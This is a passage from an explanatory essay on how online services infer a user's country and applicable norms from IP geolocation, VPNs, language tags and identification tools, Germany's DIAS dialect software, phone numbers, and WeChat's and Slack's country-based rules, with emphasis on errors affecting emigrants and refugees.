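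The databases mostly agreed with the VPN companies' claims. MaxMind's database matched 82% to 100% of each company's advertised locations, while the timing measurements could firmly confirm only 27% to 64%. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that the companies had influenced the databases, but said they had no hard evidence.

IPinfo, one of the four firms in the test by Nabi and colleagues, published a larger study in December 2025 and updated it the following April. In *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, Dowling, Martins and Donnini examined 20 VPN services and more than 150,000 addresses. For 17 of the 20 services, some traffic exited in a different country from the one advertised. The exceptions were Mullvad, IVPN and Windscribe. IPinfo never measured an exit in 38 of the countries that at least one service advertised.

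All five services that offered the Bahamas, for example, sent the traffic out in the United States. Two services offered Mogadishu in Somalia, but one's server answered a machine in Nice within 0.33 milliseconds and the other's answered a machine in London within 0.37 milliseconds, so neither can have been in Africa. A company may have good reasons for such "virtual locations", including poor local data centres or the risk that a government seizes its servers. The company can register the address as Somali, and databases that accept the owner's declaration will list it that way.

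IPinfo sells location data and advertises its own measurements as the remedy for errors in rival databases, so it has an interest in making those databases look bad. It found that widely used databases put about 8,000 addresses in the wrong country, around 5% of those it tested, but it assumed its own measurements were correct. Physics supports those measurements where replies arrive in under a millisecond, because a signal can't travel far in that time. Its percentages for each service are less reliable, because they combine countries where it measured the traffic elsewhere with countries where it could not get a usable measurement.

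Academic work has found similar problems, but at lower rates. In spring 2025, Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido connected through four large VPN services in 14 countries for *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026). They rejected 48 of 221 relay addresses, or 22%. Half were rejected because IPinfo's database listed another country, and half because a measuring device in the supposed city did not get a reply within a millisecond. A relay can fail the second test and still be in the right country, so the 22% may overstate how many were in the wrong one. But the 14 countries included the United States, France and Sweden, where VPN companies have little need to fake a location.

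Knowing a VPN server's true location is of limited use to a service that wants to apply the right norms. Suppose a man in Moscow chooses "Somalia" in his VPN app and his traffic exits from a server in Nice. A database that uses the VPN company's stated location will place him in Somalia, and one that measures the server's location will place him in France. France is correct for the server, but neither answer shows that he is in Moscow. A flag that the address belongs to a VPN would help the service more, because the service could then look at other signals or ask him.

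### Addresses that move with their users

Google apparently uses a different method to locate people who use VPNs. Proton VPN tells its customers that Google compares an IP address's location with the location data it holds for devices that use the address, and changes the location it lists if a significant number of those devices are in another area. Google may therefore place customers in the United Arab Emirates when they have chosen a server in Malaysia, if that server is popular with people in the Emirates.

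The explanation is plausible, because Google has location data from many phones. But it comes from a VPN company that had to reassure customers its product wasn't leaking their real addresses. Google's help page *Report IP problems* confirms only that Google may infer a device's country from its IP address and that corrections may take more than a month.

If Proton VPN is right, the method improves the location guess for most people on a server and makes it worse for the rest. Google may still place an Emirati in the Emirates even if she uses a VPN to avoid local restrictions. A Malaysian on the same server would also appear to be in the Emirates, though nothing about his own connection would explain why.

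Network operators have reported sudden changes that look similar. Touchet, who manages infrastructure at a hosting company, complained on an engineers' mailing list that Google had placed one of the company's addresses in Iran. A few months earlier, Google had placed the office firewall in China instead of Georgia. Another operator, in a forum post titled *Ncorrect IP Geolocation (Finland -> Russia) Causing Gemini API Access Block*, wrote that Google had placed a server in Finland in the Russian city of Izhevsk. That cut the server off from Google's Gemini models, although MaxMind and IPinfo both had it in Finland. Neither operator knew the cause. People in Iran or Russia using the addresses as relays could have caused the changes, but so could an ordinary database error.

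### X's country labels

Most services don't publish their guesses about users' countries, so outsiders can rarely compare them with what users say about themselves. X began publishing its guesses over the weekend of 22 November 2025, when it added an "About this account" panel to profiles. The panel shows, among other things, the account's country or region and the app store through which the user connected. X says it infers the location from "aggregated IP addresses", according to help text quoted by Social Media Today. This presumably means X combines the addresses an account has used over some period, so one holiday should not change the label. Other services also keep such histories, including Slack, which has used them to close accounts.

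X's location labels soon placed several accounts that posted as American patriots outside the U.S. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* lists one with a flag in its name that appeared to be in Nigeria, and several supposed Trump-supporting women who appeared to be in Thailand. Many of these labels were probably correct, but accounts that lie about their location can't be used to test the labels, because nobody outside X knows where their owners are.

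Accounts whose home country is known are better evidence, and some of them were labelled wrongly. *A new X update is pulling back the curtain on MAGA influencers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the American author Hank Green's account was labelled as being in Japan. Euronews found its own account labelled as being in the United States, and within days the label had changed to France, where the broadcaster was founded and still has offices. A company with staff in several countries may not have a single correct location.

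The Russian war bloggers whom Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien examined are a clearer example of a VPN's effect. Maryana Naumova, a powerlifter turned war correspondent, posted clips of herself in the Russian town of Gorodets, but X placed her account and several similar ones in Ireland. X warned on her profile that she might be using a VPN. Darius said that a cluster of accounts in one place may indicate a large VPN provider there. A user's claimed location can therefore differ from the one X shows whether the user is posing as a local or telling the truth.

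Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed the errors partly on an older database that X had used to estimate locations. He said the country of creation was wrong for some old accounts because the user had signed up through a VPN, or on a device whose traffic ran through another region's servers. X removed the country of creation within hours. It warns on the panel that recent travel or a temporary move can affect the location.

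Bier promised that an update would make the labels far more accurate. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying "nearly 99.99%", while Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien quote "nearly 99.9%". The first figure would mean about one wrong label in 10,000 accounts, and the second about one in 1,000. X has published neither its method nor a test, and Fortune (2025) notes that the claim could not be independently verified. Averaging many addresses should make X more accurate than a single lookup, but it can't correct the label of someone who always uses a VPN. If even one account in 100 always connects through a foreign VPN relay, neither figure can be right unless X can locate those people some other way.

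In *The Twitter/X account geolocation feature should be treated with scepticism*, O'Malley objects that the labels present an ambiguous estimate as certain, and that people quickly accept them when they confirm what they already believed. He does not think the labels are nonsense. Readers who take "Nigeria" on a profile as proof that its owner isn't American also confuse location with nationality, as in the Yahoo! case.

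X users can choose to show a wider region instead of a country, such as South Asia rather than India. X intended this for people in countries that punish speech. It also removes some errors, since a German account that the database lists in France would still be shown in Europe. It doesn't correct the location of an account whose relay is on another continent, and a region is too broad to show which country's law applies.

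Users appear to have no way to hide their location entirely, according to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), which warns that the labels put people who depend on anonymity at risk. X exempts official government accounts, saying that showing their location could help terrorists. Even the warning about accuracy is a problem for a Russian who relies on a VPN, because it shows anyone who opens her profile that she probably uses one.

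## What does a user's language reveal, and whom does it misplace?

A VPN changes a user's apparent location but not her language. People also keep their languages when they emigrate, so language can still link them to a community long after their location has changed. But language and country don't always match. Services can detect a user's language from three sources, which often conflict.

The user picks the interface language from the ones the product offers. A browser also sends each website a ranked list of preferred languages, often with regions attached, such as Austrian German first and French second. The text the user writes is a third signal, but a program has to identify its language before a service can use it.

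An example in Firefox's code, which Searchfox publishes, shows how the language of a program's menus can differ from the user's preferred language. A user asks for Polish, French and American English, in that order, but the program has no Polish version, so French is the best available match. A service that read only the menu language would place this user in France.

The woman in Berlin may have set her phone to Russian as used in Ukraine. Her browser might list Russian, Ukrainian and German, and she might write to her landlord in German and to an assistant in Russian. The region in her phone's setting is the most informative of these signals, but a service that stores only "Russian" loses it.

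### From a language tag to a country

Software records a language as a short tag, in the format Phillips and Davis set out in *Language Tags* (2009). The tag starts with a language code and may add codes for script and region. Russian as used in Ukraine is "ru-UA", and Serbian in Latin letters is "sr-Latn". Many tags contain only the language, which is not enough to determine a date format or alphabet.

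The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding text, fills these gaps with a table called "likely subtags". The table lists the script and region that most commonly go with each language, based on speaker populations and historical usage, as Lingo.dev's *How to add likely subtags to incomplete locales* explains. It is part of CLDR, Unicode's locale database. All major software systems use CLDR data, including those on all mobile phones, according to Unicode's *CLDR 48 Release Note* (2025).

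The lookup adds only the parts missing from a language tag. For Cypriot Arabic ("acy"), the table gives Latin script and Cyprus. If the tag already specifies Greek script, the software keeps it and adds only Cyprus, so Unicode CLDR's *CLDR 46 Release Note* describes a separate entry for the Greek version as unnecessary. Similarly, the software keeps Ukraine in "ru-UA" and adds only Cyrillic script, but it adds both Cyrillic script and Russia to "ru".

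These are long-standing entries:

| Language | Tag | Expanded tag | Country added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | en | en-Latn-US | United States |
| Arabic | ar | ar-Arab-EG | Egypt |
| Russian | ru | ru-Cyrl-RU | Russia |
| Kurdish | ku | ku-Latn-TR | Turkey |
| Central Kurdish | ckb | ckb-Arab-IQ | Iraq |
| Uyghur | ug | ug-Arab-CN | China |
| Tibetan | bo | bo-Tibt-CN | China |

Guessing the most likely country from a user's language can be wrong for most speakers of that language. Egypt has more Arabic speakers than any other country, but most Arabic speakers live elsewhere, and most English speakers live outside the United States.

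That hardly matters for the table's purpose, which is to help software choose scripts, formats and translations. Unicode's locale standard uses the table as the first step in matching a user's languages to the ones an app offers. The software expands the user's and the app's language tags, then compares them, applying a large penalty for a different language or script and a small one for a different region. The goal is a text the user can read, so the standard matches a Breton reader to French rather than Welsh. Breton is more closely related to Welsh, but Breton readers are more likely to understand French.

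If a service expands "ar" to Egypt and then applies Egyptian law or Egyptian views of marriage, it is using the table for something Unicode did not design it to support. Language matching can mislead in the same way. Under Unicode's rules, someone who asks for Saudi English gets British English if the app offers British, American, Indian and Guamanian versions. British spelling is a sensible choice for that user, but the match is poor evidence that the user is British.

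The lookup may return nothing for some small languages, which is arguably better than a doubtful answer when the goal is to guess a user's norms. ICU4X, a Unicode software library, normally loads only languages with at least basic coverage in CLDR. A developer has to load an extended set before the library will place Atikamekw, an Indigenous language of Quebec, in Canada.

### A Tibetan speaker in India and a Kurdish speaker from Iraq

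Dharamsala, a town in northern India, is the seat of the Tibetan government in exile. If a Tibetan speaker there has her phone's region set to India, her language tag is "bo-IN", and the lookup leaves India in place. The error occurs only when the region is missing, for example because a website saved only her language, or because a program identified Tibetan from her writing and returned only a language code. Software that then consults the table will add China as her region.

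If the service uses that guess to choose place names, it may show her "Xizang", the English name for Tibet that the Chinese government now prefers. If it uses the guess to decide which laws apply, it may withhold material about the Dalai Lama from her even though she is not subject to Chinese law.

Most Tibetan speakers live in China, so the table's entry is right for the population, but it may be wrong for a service's users. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 Tibetan speakers live in China, and a service blocked there reaches 2% of them and 60% of the speakers abroad. For every 1,000 speakers, it then has 19 users in China and 30 elsewhere, so "China" is wrong for about three in five of its Tibetan-speaking users. The service can't correct this from the table alone, but it could with its own user figures.

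Kurdish is harder because the name covers several varieties. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) lists five that linguists commonly distinguish, but notes that linguists have no consensus on how to divide the language. Northern Kurdish, or Kurmanji, is common in Turkey and parts of Syria, Iraq and Iran. Most Kurds in Iraq and Iran speak Central Kurdish, or Sorani, according to *From Dialect Gaps to Identity Maps* (2025). Kurds in Turkey use Latin letters, while Sorani speakers mostly use Arabic script.

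The code "ku" nominally covers all of these. An old design draft, Unicode CLDR's *BCP 47 Changes (DRAFT)*, tentatively paired it with Northern Kurdish and proposed Latin script as the default. A Sorani speaker from Sulaymaniyah in Iraq who picks "Kurdish" from a menu may therefore get the wrong alphabet and the wrong country. He will notice the alphabet at once, but he may never see that the service has placed him in Turkey. This can matter because "Kurdistan Region" is the official name of the part of Iraq he comes from, while in Turkey the word "Kurdistan" is highly contentious politically.

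If software maps the language code "ckb" (Sorani Kurdish) to Iraq, it places Sorani speakers from Iraq correctly but misplaces those from Iran. It may also place a Kurmanji speaker from Duhok, in northern Iraq, in Turkey, even if it has identified her language perfectly. More precise language codes reduce these mistakes but don't eliminate them, because Sorani and Kurmanji are each spoken in more than one country.

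### Speakers who disappear from the signal

Phone makers translate their menus into dozens of languages, while linguists count about 7,000 living ones. Speakers of most small languages therefore have to set their phones to another one, usually the majority language of their country.

A Kurdish speaker in Diyarbakır, in south-eastern Turkey, might set her phone to Turkish because it has no Kurdish menus. A service that uses this setting to infer that she lives in Turkey would be correct, but the setting doesn't distinguish her from a Turkish speaker in Ankara. If the service then assumes she shares the majority's view of Kurdish-language schooling, it may attribute the wrong norms to her.

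When a product doesn't offer a language, its maker's statistics can miss the people who speak it. If 70 of 100 users in a town speak Kurdish at home but all 100 use Turkish menus, the usage figures show no Kurdish speakers, and a company that relies on those figures will see little reason to add Kurdish. Browser preferences could reveal some of these speakers, but only those who have added Kurdish to their list of languages.

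CLDR also has entries that go from a country to a likely language, and these can hide minorities too. The entry for Benin, in West Africa, is French, the official language, though most people there grow up with Fon, Yoruba or another African language. French is often a reasonable default for menus, but it is weak evidence of which community a particular Beninese user belongs to.

What people write could in principle reveal a community that other signals miss. But many bilingual people write to an assistant in the majority language, perhaps because they expect better answers in it. The language they choose may also change the advice the model gives.

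### How often software misidentifies a language

Language identification programs rely on characteristic words and letter sequences, and they do very well on clean text in large languages. To test them on ordinary web pages, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had more than 80 volunteers, mostly native speakers who work on language technology, label 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. The researchers scored eight tools by F1, which combines precision (the share of texts labelled Breton that are Breton) with recall (the share of Breton texts that the tool finds). A perfect score is 100.

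GlotLID, a tool that covers more than 1,800 languages, scored 96.5 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it supports. The best score on the web lines was 79.3, from Google's older CLD2, which supports only 68 of the 109 varieties. Both web scores may overstate the tools' accuracy. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing software to find texts for the volunteers to label, so languages that no tool recognizes were unlikely to be included.

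Many of the errors come from short lines full of names, and many messages to an assistant look like this too. GlotLID labelled an English line listing the Champions League, Liverpool and Real Madrid as Banjar, a language of Borneo. In another listed error, GlotLID was very probably right. It labelled a line about China's suppression of Uyghur religious freedom as Uyghur, and the words look like Uyghur in Latin letters, but the human label is Uzbek. A service that passed this correct label to the likely-subtags table would place the writer in China.

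General-purpose language models also do worse on small languages than on large ones. On a mixture of test sets, GPT-5 scored 91.8 over 76 widely supported languages and 70.3 over 1,351 languages. GlotLID scored 93.5 and 90.0, but it was trained on Bible translations, which also supplied much of the test material for small languages. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, and its current models may well do better.

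A tool can also fail because a language isn't on its list. In *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), two of eight tools score perfectly on Limbu, a language of Nepal and north-eastern India, and the other six score zero, probably because they have no label for it. Unless such a tool can reject a text, it assigns Limbu speakers to some other language.

Closely related languages are the hardest to tell apart. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) tested their own language identification tool on speeches from the parliaments of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia, whose standard languages are largely mutually intelligible. The test data recorded each speaker's country rather than the language, so the experiment comes close to directly testing whether a tool can guess a country from text.

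| Label | Speakers from that country among those given the label | Speakers from that country whom the tool found |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 12% | 48% |
| Croatian | 87% | 79% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 95% | 54% |

The percentages refer to sentences. When the tool labeled a sentence "Bosnian", the speaker was from Bosnia only about one time in nine. This is partly because the sample had just 153 sentences from Bosnia and more than 2,400 from Croatia and Serbia, so mislabeling even a modest share of the latter as Bosnian produced more wrong "Bosnian" labels than correct ones.

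Fedorova and colleagues inspected a sample of errors by hand and judged about a fifth of the sentences wholly ambiguous, so even a better program couldn't place those speakers from the words alone. On posts by Twitter users, their tool and GlotLID never gave the same label, so a service couldn't use agreement between them to decide which labels to trust.

The previous version of the language identification tool had no label for Serbian in Latin script, so it classified such texts as Bosnian or Croatian. About half of the "Bosnian" text in one large web collection turned out to be Serbian. That version also confused Tibetan with Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. For the new version, Fedorova and colleagues added the missing Serbian label but merged eight Arabic dialects into one label, and Dari with Iranian Persian. The merged labels are more reliable but less useful for guessing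 a user's country, since Afghans writing in Dari and Iranians writing in Persian now get the same one.

Even a good language-identification tool is unreliable for rare languages. If one message in 10,000 is in Breton and the tool wrongly labels 0.1% of the others as Breton, it will produce about ten false labels for each message that really is in Breton. Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a model had a median F1 of 98 on test data, but the web texts it collected were, at the median, only 5% in the intended language.

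### Germany's dialect test for asylum seekers

Speech contains clues that writing lacks, including accent. Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used software called DIAS since 2017 to infer asylum seekers' origins from these clues. DIAS is the most closely documented attempt to infer a place of origin from language, and its errors can have serious consequences for the people it assesses.

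BAMF's *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, an internal instruction, allows officials to request a speech sample when an applicant has no valid passport or when they doubt the applicant's account or documents. The applicant describes a picture by telephone for about two minutes in their mother tongue. DIAS compares the sounds, and to some extent the sentence structure, with statistical models of each dialect and lists the probability of each. *Where Are You Really From?* (Juliane Beck, Verfassungsblog, 2026) gives the example of 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. An official then compares the most likely dialect with the country the applicant has named.

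The software distinguishes five broad Arabic dialects, plus Dari and Persian, and labels anything else as another language or dialect. Even a correct result would often not identify the speaker's country, because Levantine Arabic is spoken in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, and Maghrebi Arabic is spoken from Morocco to Libya.

Most of the published figures come from two answers that the German federal government (Bundesregierung) gave to members of parliament: *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (August 2022) and *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (November 2023).

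| Period | Uses of DIAS | Recognition rate, Arabic dialects | Reports that did not support the applicant's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,923 | about 80% | 21% |
| 2021 | 15,052 | about 85% after retraining | 22% |
| 2022 | 29,632 | about 85% | 22% |
| January–June 2023 | 22,947 | about 87% after retraining | 19% |

The rate had been about 80% since 2017. The Dari and Persian models started at 73% in July 2022 and the Pashto model at 78%. The agency dropped Pashto in April 2023. In 2026 it gave Beck a figure of "up to 85%", slightly below the one for 2023. The German government puts spending on the software at roughly €4 million from 2017 to the summer of 2022.

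DIAS's recognition rate of 87% means that it got the dialect wrong in about 13% of the test samples. The government says DIAS has no "error rate" because its result is only one hint among several, which officials discuss with the applicant at the hearing. This describes the procedure fairly, but a hint can still be wrong, and the rate of wrong hints is an error rate. The government's answers do not describe the test samples, so it is unclear whether they resemble the speech of nervous applicants on a telephone line.

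The share of unsupportive reports mixes false claims with the software's mistakes, so it is not an error rate either. As a rough calculation, suppose 90 of 100 applicants are truthful, the software misreads 15% of them, and every misreading conflicts with the country they named. Then 13 or 14 truthful people get an unsupportive report, well over half of the 22 or so such reports in a typical year. The real number may be lower, since some misreadings would still fit the applicant's country.

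The results for individual nationalities are less stable than the totals. The share of reports that did not support Yemeni applicants rose from 9% in 2021 to 72% in the first half of 2022, and for Sudanese applicants from 46% to 71%. The software has no separate model for Yemeni or Sudanese Arabic. These percentages may be based on very few reports, since 13 out of 18 would give 72%, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a rise. A change in the software, or in how officials matched dialects to Yemen, seems more plausible than a sudden increase in applicants falsely claiming to be Yemeni.

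Critics object to the inference as well as the error rate. Members of parliament from Die Linke pointed out that people's speech changes over their lives and that language borders only partly follow national ones. Beck adds that DIAS is likely to do worst with people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and those who have spent years in several countries on the way to Germany. Officials can't easily exempt these people, because their origin is what the test is supposed to establish. The main conclusion of Mrkaja's *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (2025) is that the agency's digital tools are expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful.

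The agency's safeguards depend on how officials treat the report. An applicant can contest it at the hearing, and the agency can commission a separate language analysis in exceptional cases. But Beck reports that the agency could not say how much weight the result carries in a decision, and that it does not properly train its staff on the software's limits. For applicants without papers, dialect may be the only evidence of origin besides their own word. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, but the results were still unpublished by June 2026.

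The system still has no Kurdish model. The government announced in 2022 that it planned one, but Kurdish is on neither the government's 2023 list of supported languages nor Beck's 2026 list. A Kurd from Syria who gives the sample in Kurdish should get the result "other language", which at least does not assign him to Turkey.

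## What do phone numbers and account histories get wrong about emigrants and refugees?

Officials test an asylum seeker's dialect to learn where the person used to live. Online services usually want to know whose rules apply to a user today, but several of their signals also reflect the past. All four signals in this table can be accurate and still be poor evidence of where someone lives now.

| Signal | What it records | What changes it |
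|---|---|---|
| Country code of a phone number | The numbering plan the number comes from | The user registers a new number |
| SIM card | The operator that issued it, and that operator's country | The user swaps the card or adds a second one |
| Sign-up country | The country the service guessed, or the user chose, when the account opened | Often nothing |
| Login history | The country the service guessed at each visit | Every new login adds an entry |

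A country code does not always identify a single country. Russia and Kazakhstan share +7, and the United States, Canada and much of the Caribbean share +1, so a service has to check the next digits too. A SIM identifies the country more precisely, and if that country differs from the network's, the user is probably roaming.

Login history is the most informative of the four if the service keeps the dates. Five years of logins from Tehran followed by three from Vancouver look like a move, while ten days of logins from Tehran during the Vancouver years look like a visit. A service that stores only that an account once connected from Iran can't distinguish the two.

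The sign-up country is still right for most users. The United Nations counted 304 million international migrants in 2024, a little under 4% of the world's population. But one service after another gets the same people wrong, and the errors are much more common among accounts from countries that many people have fled, such as Ukraine, which still had more than five million refugees abroad in 2025.

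### Ukrainian numbers in the European Union

Many Ukrainians abroad have good reason to keep their old numbers, because their banks send login codes to those numbers and their relatives know them by heart. Keeping one has also become cheap, since Ukraine joined the EU's roaming area on 1 January 2026 and customers of Ukrainian operators now pay domestic rates for calls, texts and data in EU countries. Many operators had already kept roaming prices low since 2022 under a voluntary agreement. The scheme is meant for travellers, so the EU's fair-use rules still allow a surcharge for customers who both spend more time and use their phones more abroad than at home over four months.

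Cheap roaming affects the IP address as well as the number. The woman in Berlin has a German IP address on her home Wi-Fi but probably a Ukrainian one when she goes out and uses her Ukrainian SIM, so her apparent country can change during the day.

Her IP address and phone number now both point to Ukraine, but they come from the same SIM, so the second signal adds almost no evidence to the first. A service that counts matching signals would still assign a higher probability to the wrong answer.

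### The WeChat filter that follows a number abroad

Tencent's messaging app WeChat is the best-documented example of a service that applies different norms depending on a user's phone number. The main study is *One App, Two Systems* (2016), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. WeChat checks messages on Tencent's servers, so the researchers could not extract a list of banned words from the app. Instead, they registered four accounts, two with mainland Chinese numbers, one with a Canadian number and one with an American number. They then sent 26,821 keywords from the block lists of other apps used in China and recorded which ones arrived.

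In group chats, the filter blocked messages from Chinese accounts if they contained any of 174 keywords or keyword combinations. One blocked message mentioned having a birthday on June 4 (the date of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre), being a student, and reading about democracy movements, though each of these phrases got through alone. In one-to-one chats, the filter blocked only the name of the spiritual movement Falun Gong in June 2016, and nothing from the list in August. The researchers could find only words they thought to test, so 174 is a minimum for that summer.

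Citizen Lab ran a second experiment to separate the effect of the number from that of location. It tested the million most popular websites through WeChat's link checker with a Canadian account on an American network, a Chinese account on an American network, and a Chinese account on a Chinese network. WeChat blocked 41 sites for the Chinese account on both networks but not for the Canadian account. About three-quarters were gambling sites and a fifth were news media. A Chinese number was enough to trigger these blocks, even in North America. But Citizen Lab did not test a Canadian account on a Chinese network. Location also had some effect, since WeChat skipped its usual warning page for 24 other sites only on the American network.

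WeChat's message filter stayed on after a user linked the account to a foreign number, which is the finding that matters most for emigrants. A student who registered in Chengdu, moved to Toronto and linked her account to a Canadian number was still subject to it. The Japanese app LINE had also filtered accounts with mainland numbers, but its filter did not persist after such a change. In 2013 WeChat displayed a notice about local laws when it blocked a message, but by 2016 it blocked messages without notice, so the student and her friend would discover a missing message only if they compared their chats.

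Citizen Lab offered three possible explanations for the filter's persistence but could not determine which was true. It might have been a programming oversight. Tencent might have kept all China-only features together, including the filter, so that travellers didn't lose their mobile wallets. Or it might have wanted to keep Chinese citizens under the filter wherever they went. An oversight looks less likely now, because Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* described the same persistence in May 2020, more than three years after the first report made it public.

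### Why a number suits Tencent better than an IP address

WeChat's censorship may once have relied more on location. In May 2013, Citizen Lab found that an account with an American number could not send "Falun Gong" from a Chinese network but could from an American one. By December, an account with a Chinese number could not send it from Canada. Early in 2014, the researchers could no longer reproduce the blocking, even with a VPN relay in China and a faked GPS position. These results fit a shift from blocking by network to blocking by phone number, though a few tests of one or two phrases are weak evidence.

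Tencent has to decide which accounts fall under Chinese rules, and for that purpose a phone number is a better signal than an IP address. If the company relied on IP addresses, a mainland user could escape the filter by turning on a VPN or spending a weekend in Bangkok, and a Canadian changing planes in Shanghai would be subject to it. A phone number stays the same in all these cases, and Chinese operators check identity documents before they issue one. In the South China Morning Post's *Tencent draws a line between WeChat and Weixin*, the Shanghai lawyer You Yunting called the number "obviously an effective way" to sort users' data.

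The same stability makes the number a bad signal for emigrants, because it looks the same for someone who has been away for two weeks and someone who left ten years ago. Tencent could use login histories to tell them apart, and it already derives a location from IP addresses to catch fraudulent logins.

### What has changed since 2021

Tencent runs two services in the same app, Weixin for people with mainland Chinese numbers and WeChat for everyone else. In 2021, shortly before China's new data protection law took effect, it began asking Weixin users who had attached foreign numbers to switch to WeChat accounts. It promised to move their data to its overseas servers within ten working days, and warned that they might lose features such as live streaming and the health codes that people then needed to enter many public buildings. The South China Morning Post reported that users could ignore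 the request but would keep receiving it.

WeChat has since made conversion mandatory for anyone who changes from a Chinese to a foreign number, or the reverse. The rule is in its June 2023 privacy policy (WeChat, 2023) and remains in the April 2026 version, *Steps to Protect Your Privacy*. Under the written policy, the student in Toronto can now leave the Chinese terms by changing her number, which she could not do in 2016.

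It is less certain whether conversion also ends the censorship. Reporters Without Borders' *Investigating WeChat (Part 3)* describes the tie to Weixin as "believed to be permanent", but adds that WeChat disputes this. Citizen Lab's *Privacy in the WeChat Ecosystem Explained* (2023) doesn't resolve the question because the researchers used only an American number. A simple test would be to convert an old Chinese account and then use it to send currently blocked words to another foreign account.

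Converting her account would not take her entirely out of the Chinese system. Messages to or from an account under Chinese terms still pass through the filter, so her chats with her parents in Chengdu would still be filtered. WeChat also tells users that contacting someone on Weixin makes them subject to Weixin's terms as well as WeChat's.

Experiments in Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* showed that Tencent also monitored files sent between accounts with foreign numbers. In late 2019, WeChat did not block sensitive documents the first time someone sent them, because it needed time to analyse them. The researchers sent new documents about Falun Gong among three Canadian accounts, then sent the same documents to a group that included a Chinese account. WeChat blocked every document immediately, so it must already have analysed them in the Canadian chat.

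In a stronger test, the researchers altered 20 harmless pictures so that each had the same digital fingerprint as a politically sensitive one. After they sent the sensitive pictures among the Canadian accounts, WeChat blocked all 20 harmless ones in the group with the Chinese account. When they didn't send the sensitive pictures first, WeChat blocked none. A foreign number thus protected users from censorship but not from surveillance, at least on the days of the tests.

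WeChat's rule would affect the woman in Berlin differently. It treats users as "located" wherever their current number comes from. With her Ukrainian number, she would have a contract with Tencent's company in Singapore, while her neighbour with a German number would have one with its company in the Netherlands. European data protection law covers people in the EU whatever their number, so she should have the same rights under it, but she might write to the wrong company when she tried to use them.

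WeChat at least shows users which group it has put them in, which few services do as plainly. The latest version displays either "WeChat" or "Weixin" above the list of chats.

### How Slack closed accounts over old trips

Slack, a workplace messaging service, made a similar mistake with IP addresses. American sanctions restrict what companies may provide in places such as Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Syria and Crimea. On 19 December 2018, Slack updated how it used location data to comply with the sanctions, and began closing accounts it had linked to these places. It told users the closure was "effective immediately" and gave them no obvious way to appeal.

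One of the people whose Slack accounts were closed was Amir Abdi, a computer scientist from Iran who lived in Canada and worked at the University of British Columbia (Global Voices, 2018). Others lived in Finland and the United States, and one was a Belgian who had travelled to Iran a few years earlier. One company lost its only Slack administrator because its chief technology officer had taken a holiday in Crimea, according to SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018). Slack also told reporters that it would shut an entire workspace if the primary owner's address came from an embargoed country, so one person's trip could lock out all their colleagues.

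The Independent's *Slack bans people who used app while on holiday* describes a woman who had opened her account years before on a legal trip to Cuba. She had not been to Cuba or any other sanctioned country since, but she lost years of messages from an organization she had co-founded. Slack appears to have given more weight to the country where she signed up than to her account history since then.

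Several of the Iranians suspected that Slack had singled them out by ethnicity. Slack denied this in *An apology and an update* (2018), saying that it relied mainly on IP addresses and had no information about users' nationality or ethnicity. The closures of the Belgian's account and the account opened in Cuba support that explanation.

But a rule that ignores ethnicity can still mostly affect one group. Suppose a service has 1,000 users who emigrated from Iran and 99,000 others. The emigrants are the most likely to have family in Iran, so suppose half of them have logged in while visiting, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. If the service closes every account with an Iranian login, it closes about 600, and five in six belong to emigrants.

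Slack restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake, but declined to tell the Associated Press how many users it had affected (*Slack*, 2018). It also changed its rule to block connections from an embargoed country while the user was there and restore access when she left. Slack still relied on IP addresses, but it no longer treated an old address as a fact about the person. This removed most of the harm to emigrants without any improvement in geolocation.

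### The same mistake with passports, languages and numbers

Other companies have confused a link to a sanctioned country with presence in it. EFF, an American digital rights group, described the case of Amir Shafi, an Iranian citizen living in Switzerland. In 2013 Airbnb asked him to verify his identity, so he uploaded his Iranian passport. Airbnb confirmed the verification within minutes but closed his account hours later, citing limits on "residents of certain countries", although the passport proved his nationality rather than his residence. Airbnb later explained that customers could pass the check by proving they were in an unrestricted country, and it reopened his account.

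Language has had the same effect. An Apple shop in the American state of Georgia refused to sell an iPad to Sahar Sabet, an Iranian-American, after an employee heard her speaking Persian. The State Department responded that no American law or policy barred such a sale to someone who would use the product in the United States, even an Iranian citizen. Sabet knew what had happened and could contest it, but an automated check could apply the same inference to thousands of people without telling them.

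In January 2020, during a confrontation between Iran and the United States, EFF listed more cases. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had closed the account of a computer science professor at a Canadian university. GoFundMe had suspended two Canadian campaigns to pay for a memorial to people killed when Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner. EFF acknowledged that the rules are hard to interpret, but it blamed companies for poor explanations and called for clear notices and appeals. According to its trade policy, GitHub now has an appeal process and a US Treasury licence to serve developers in Iran.

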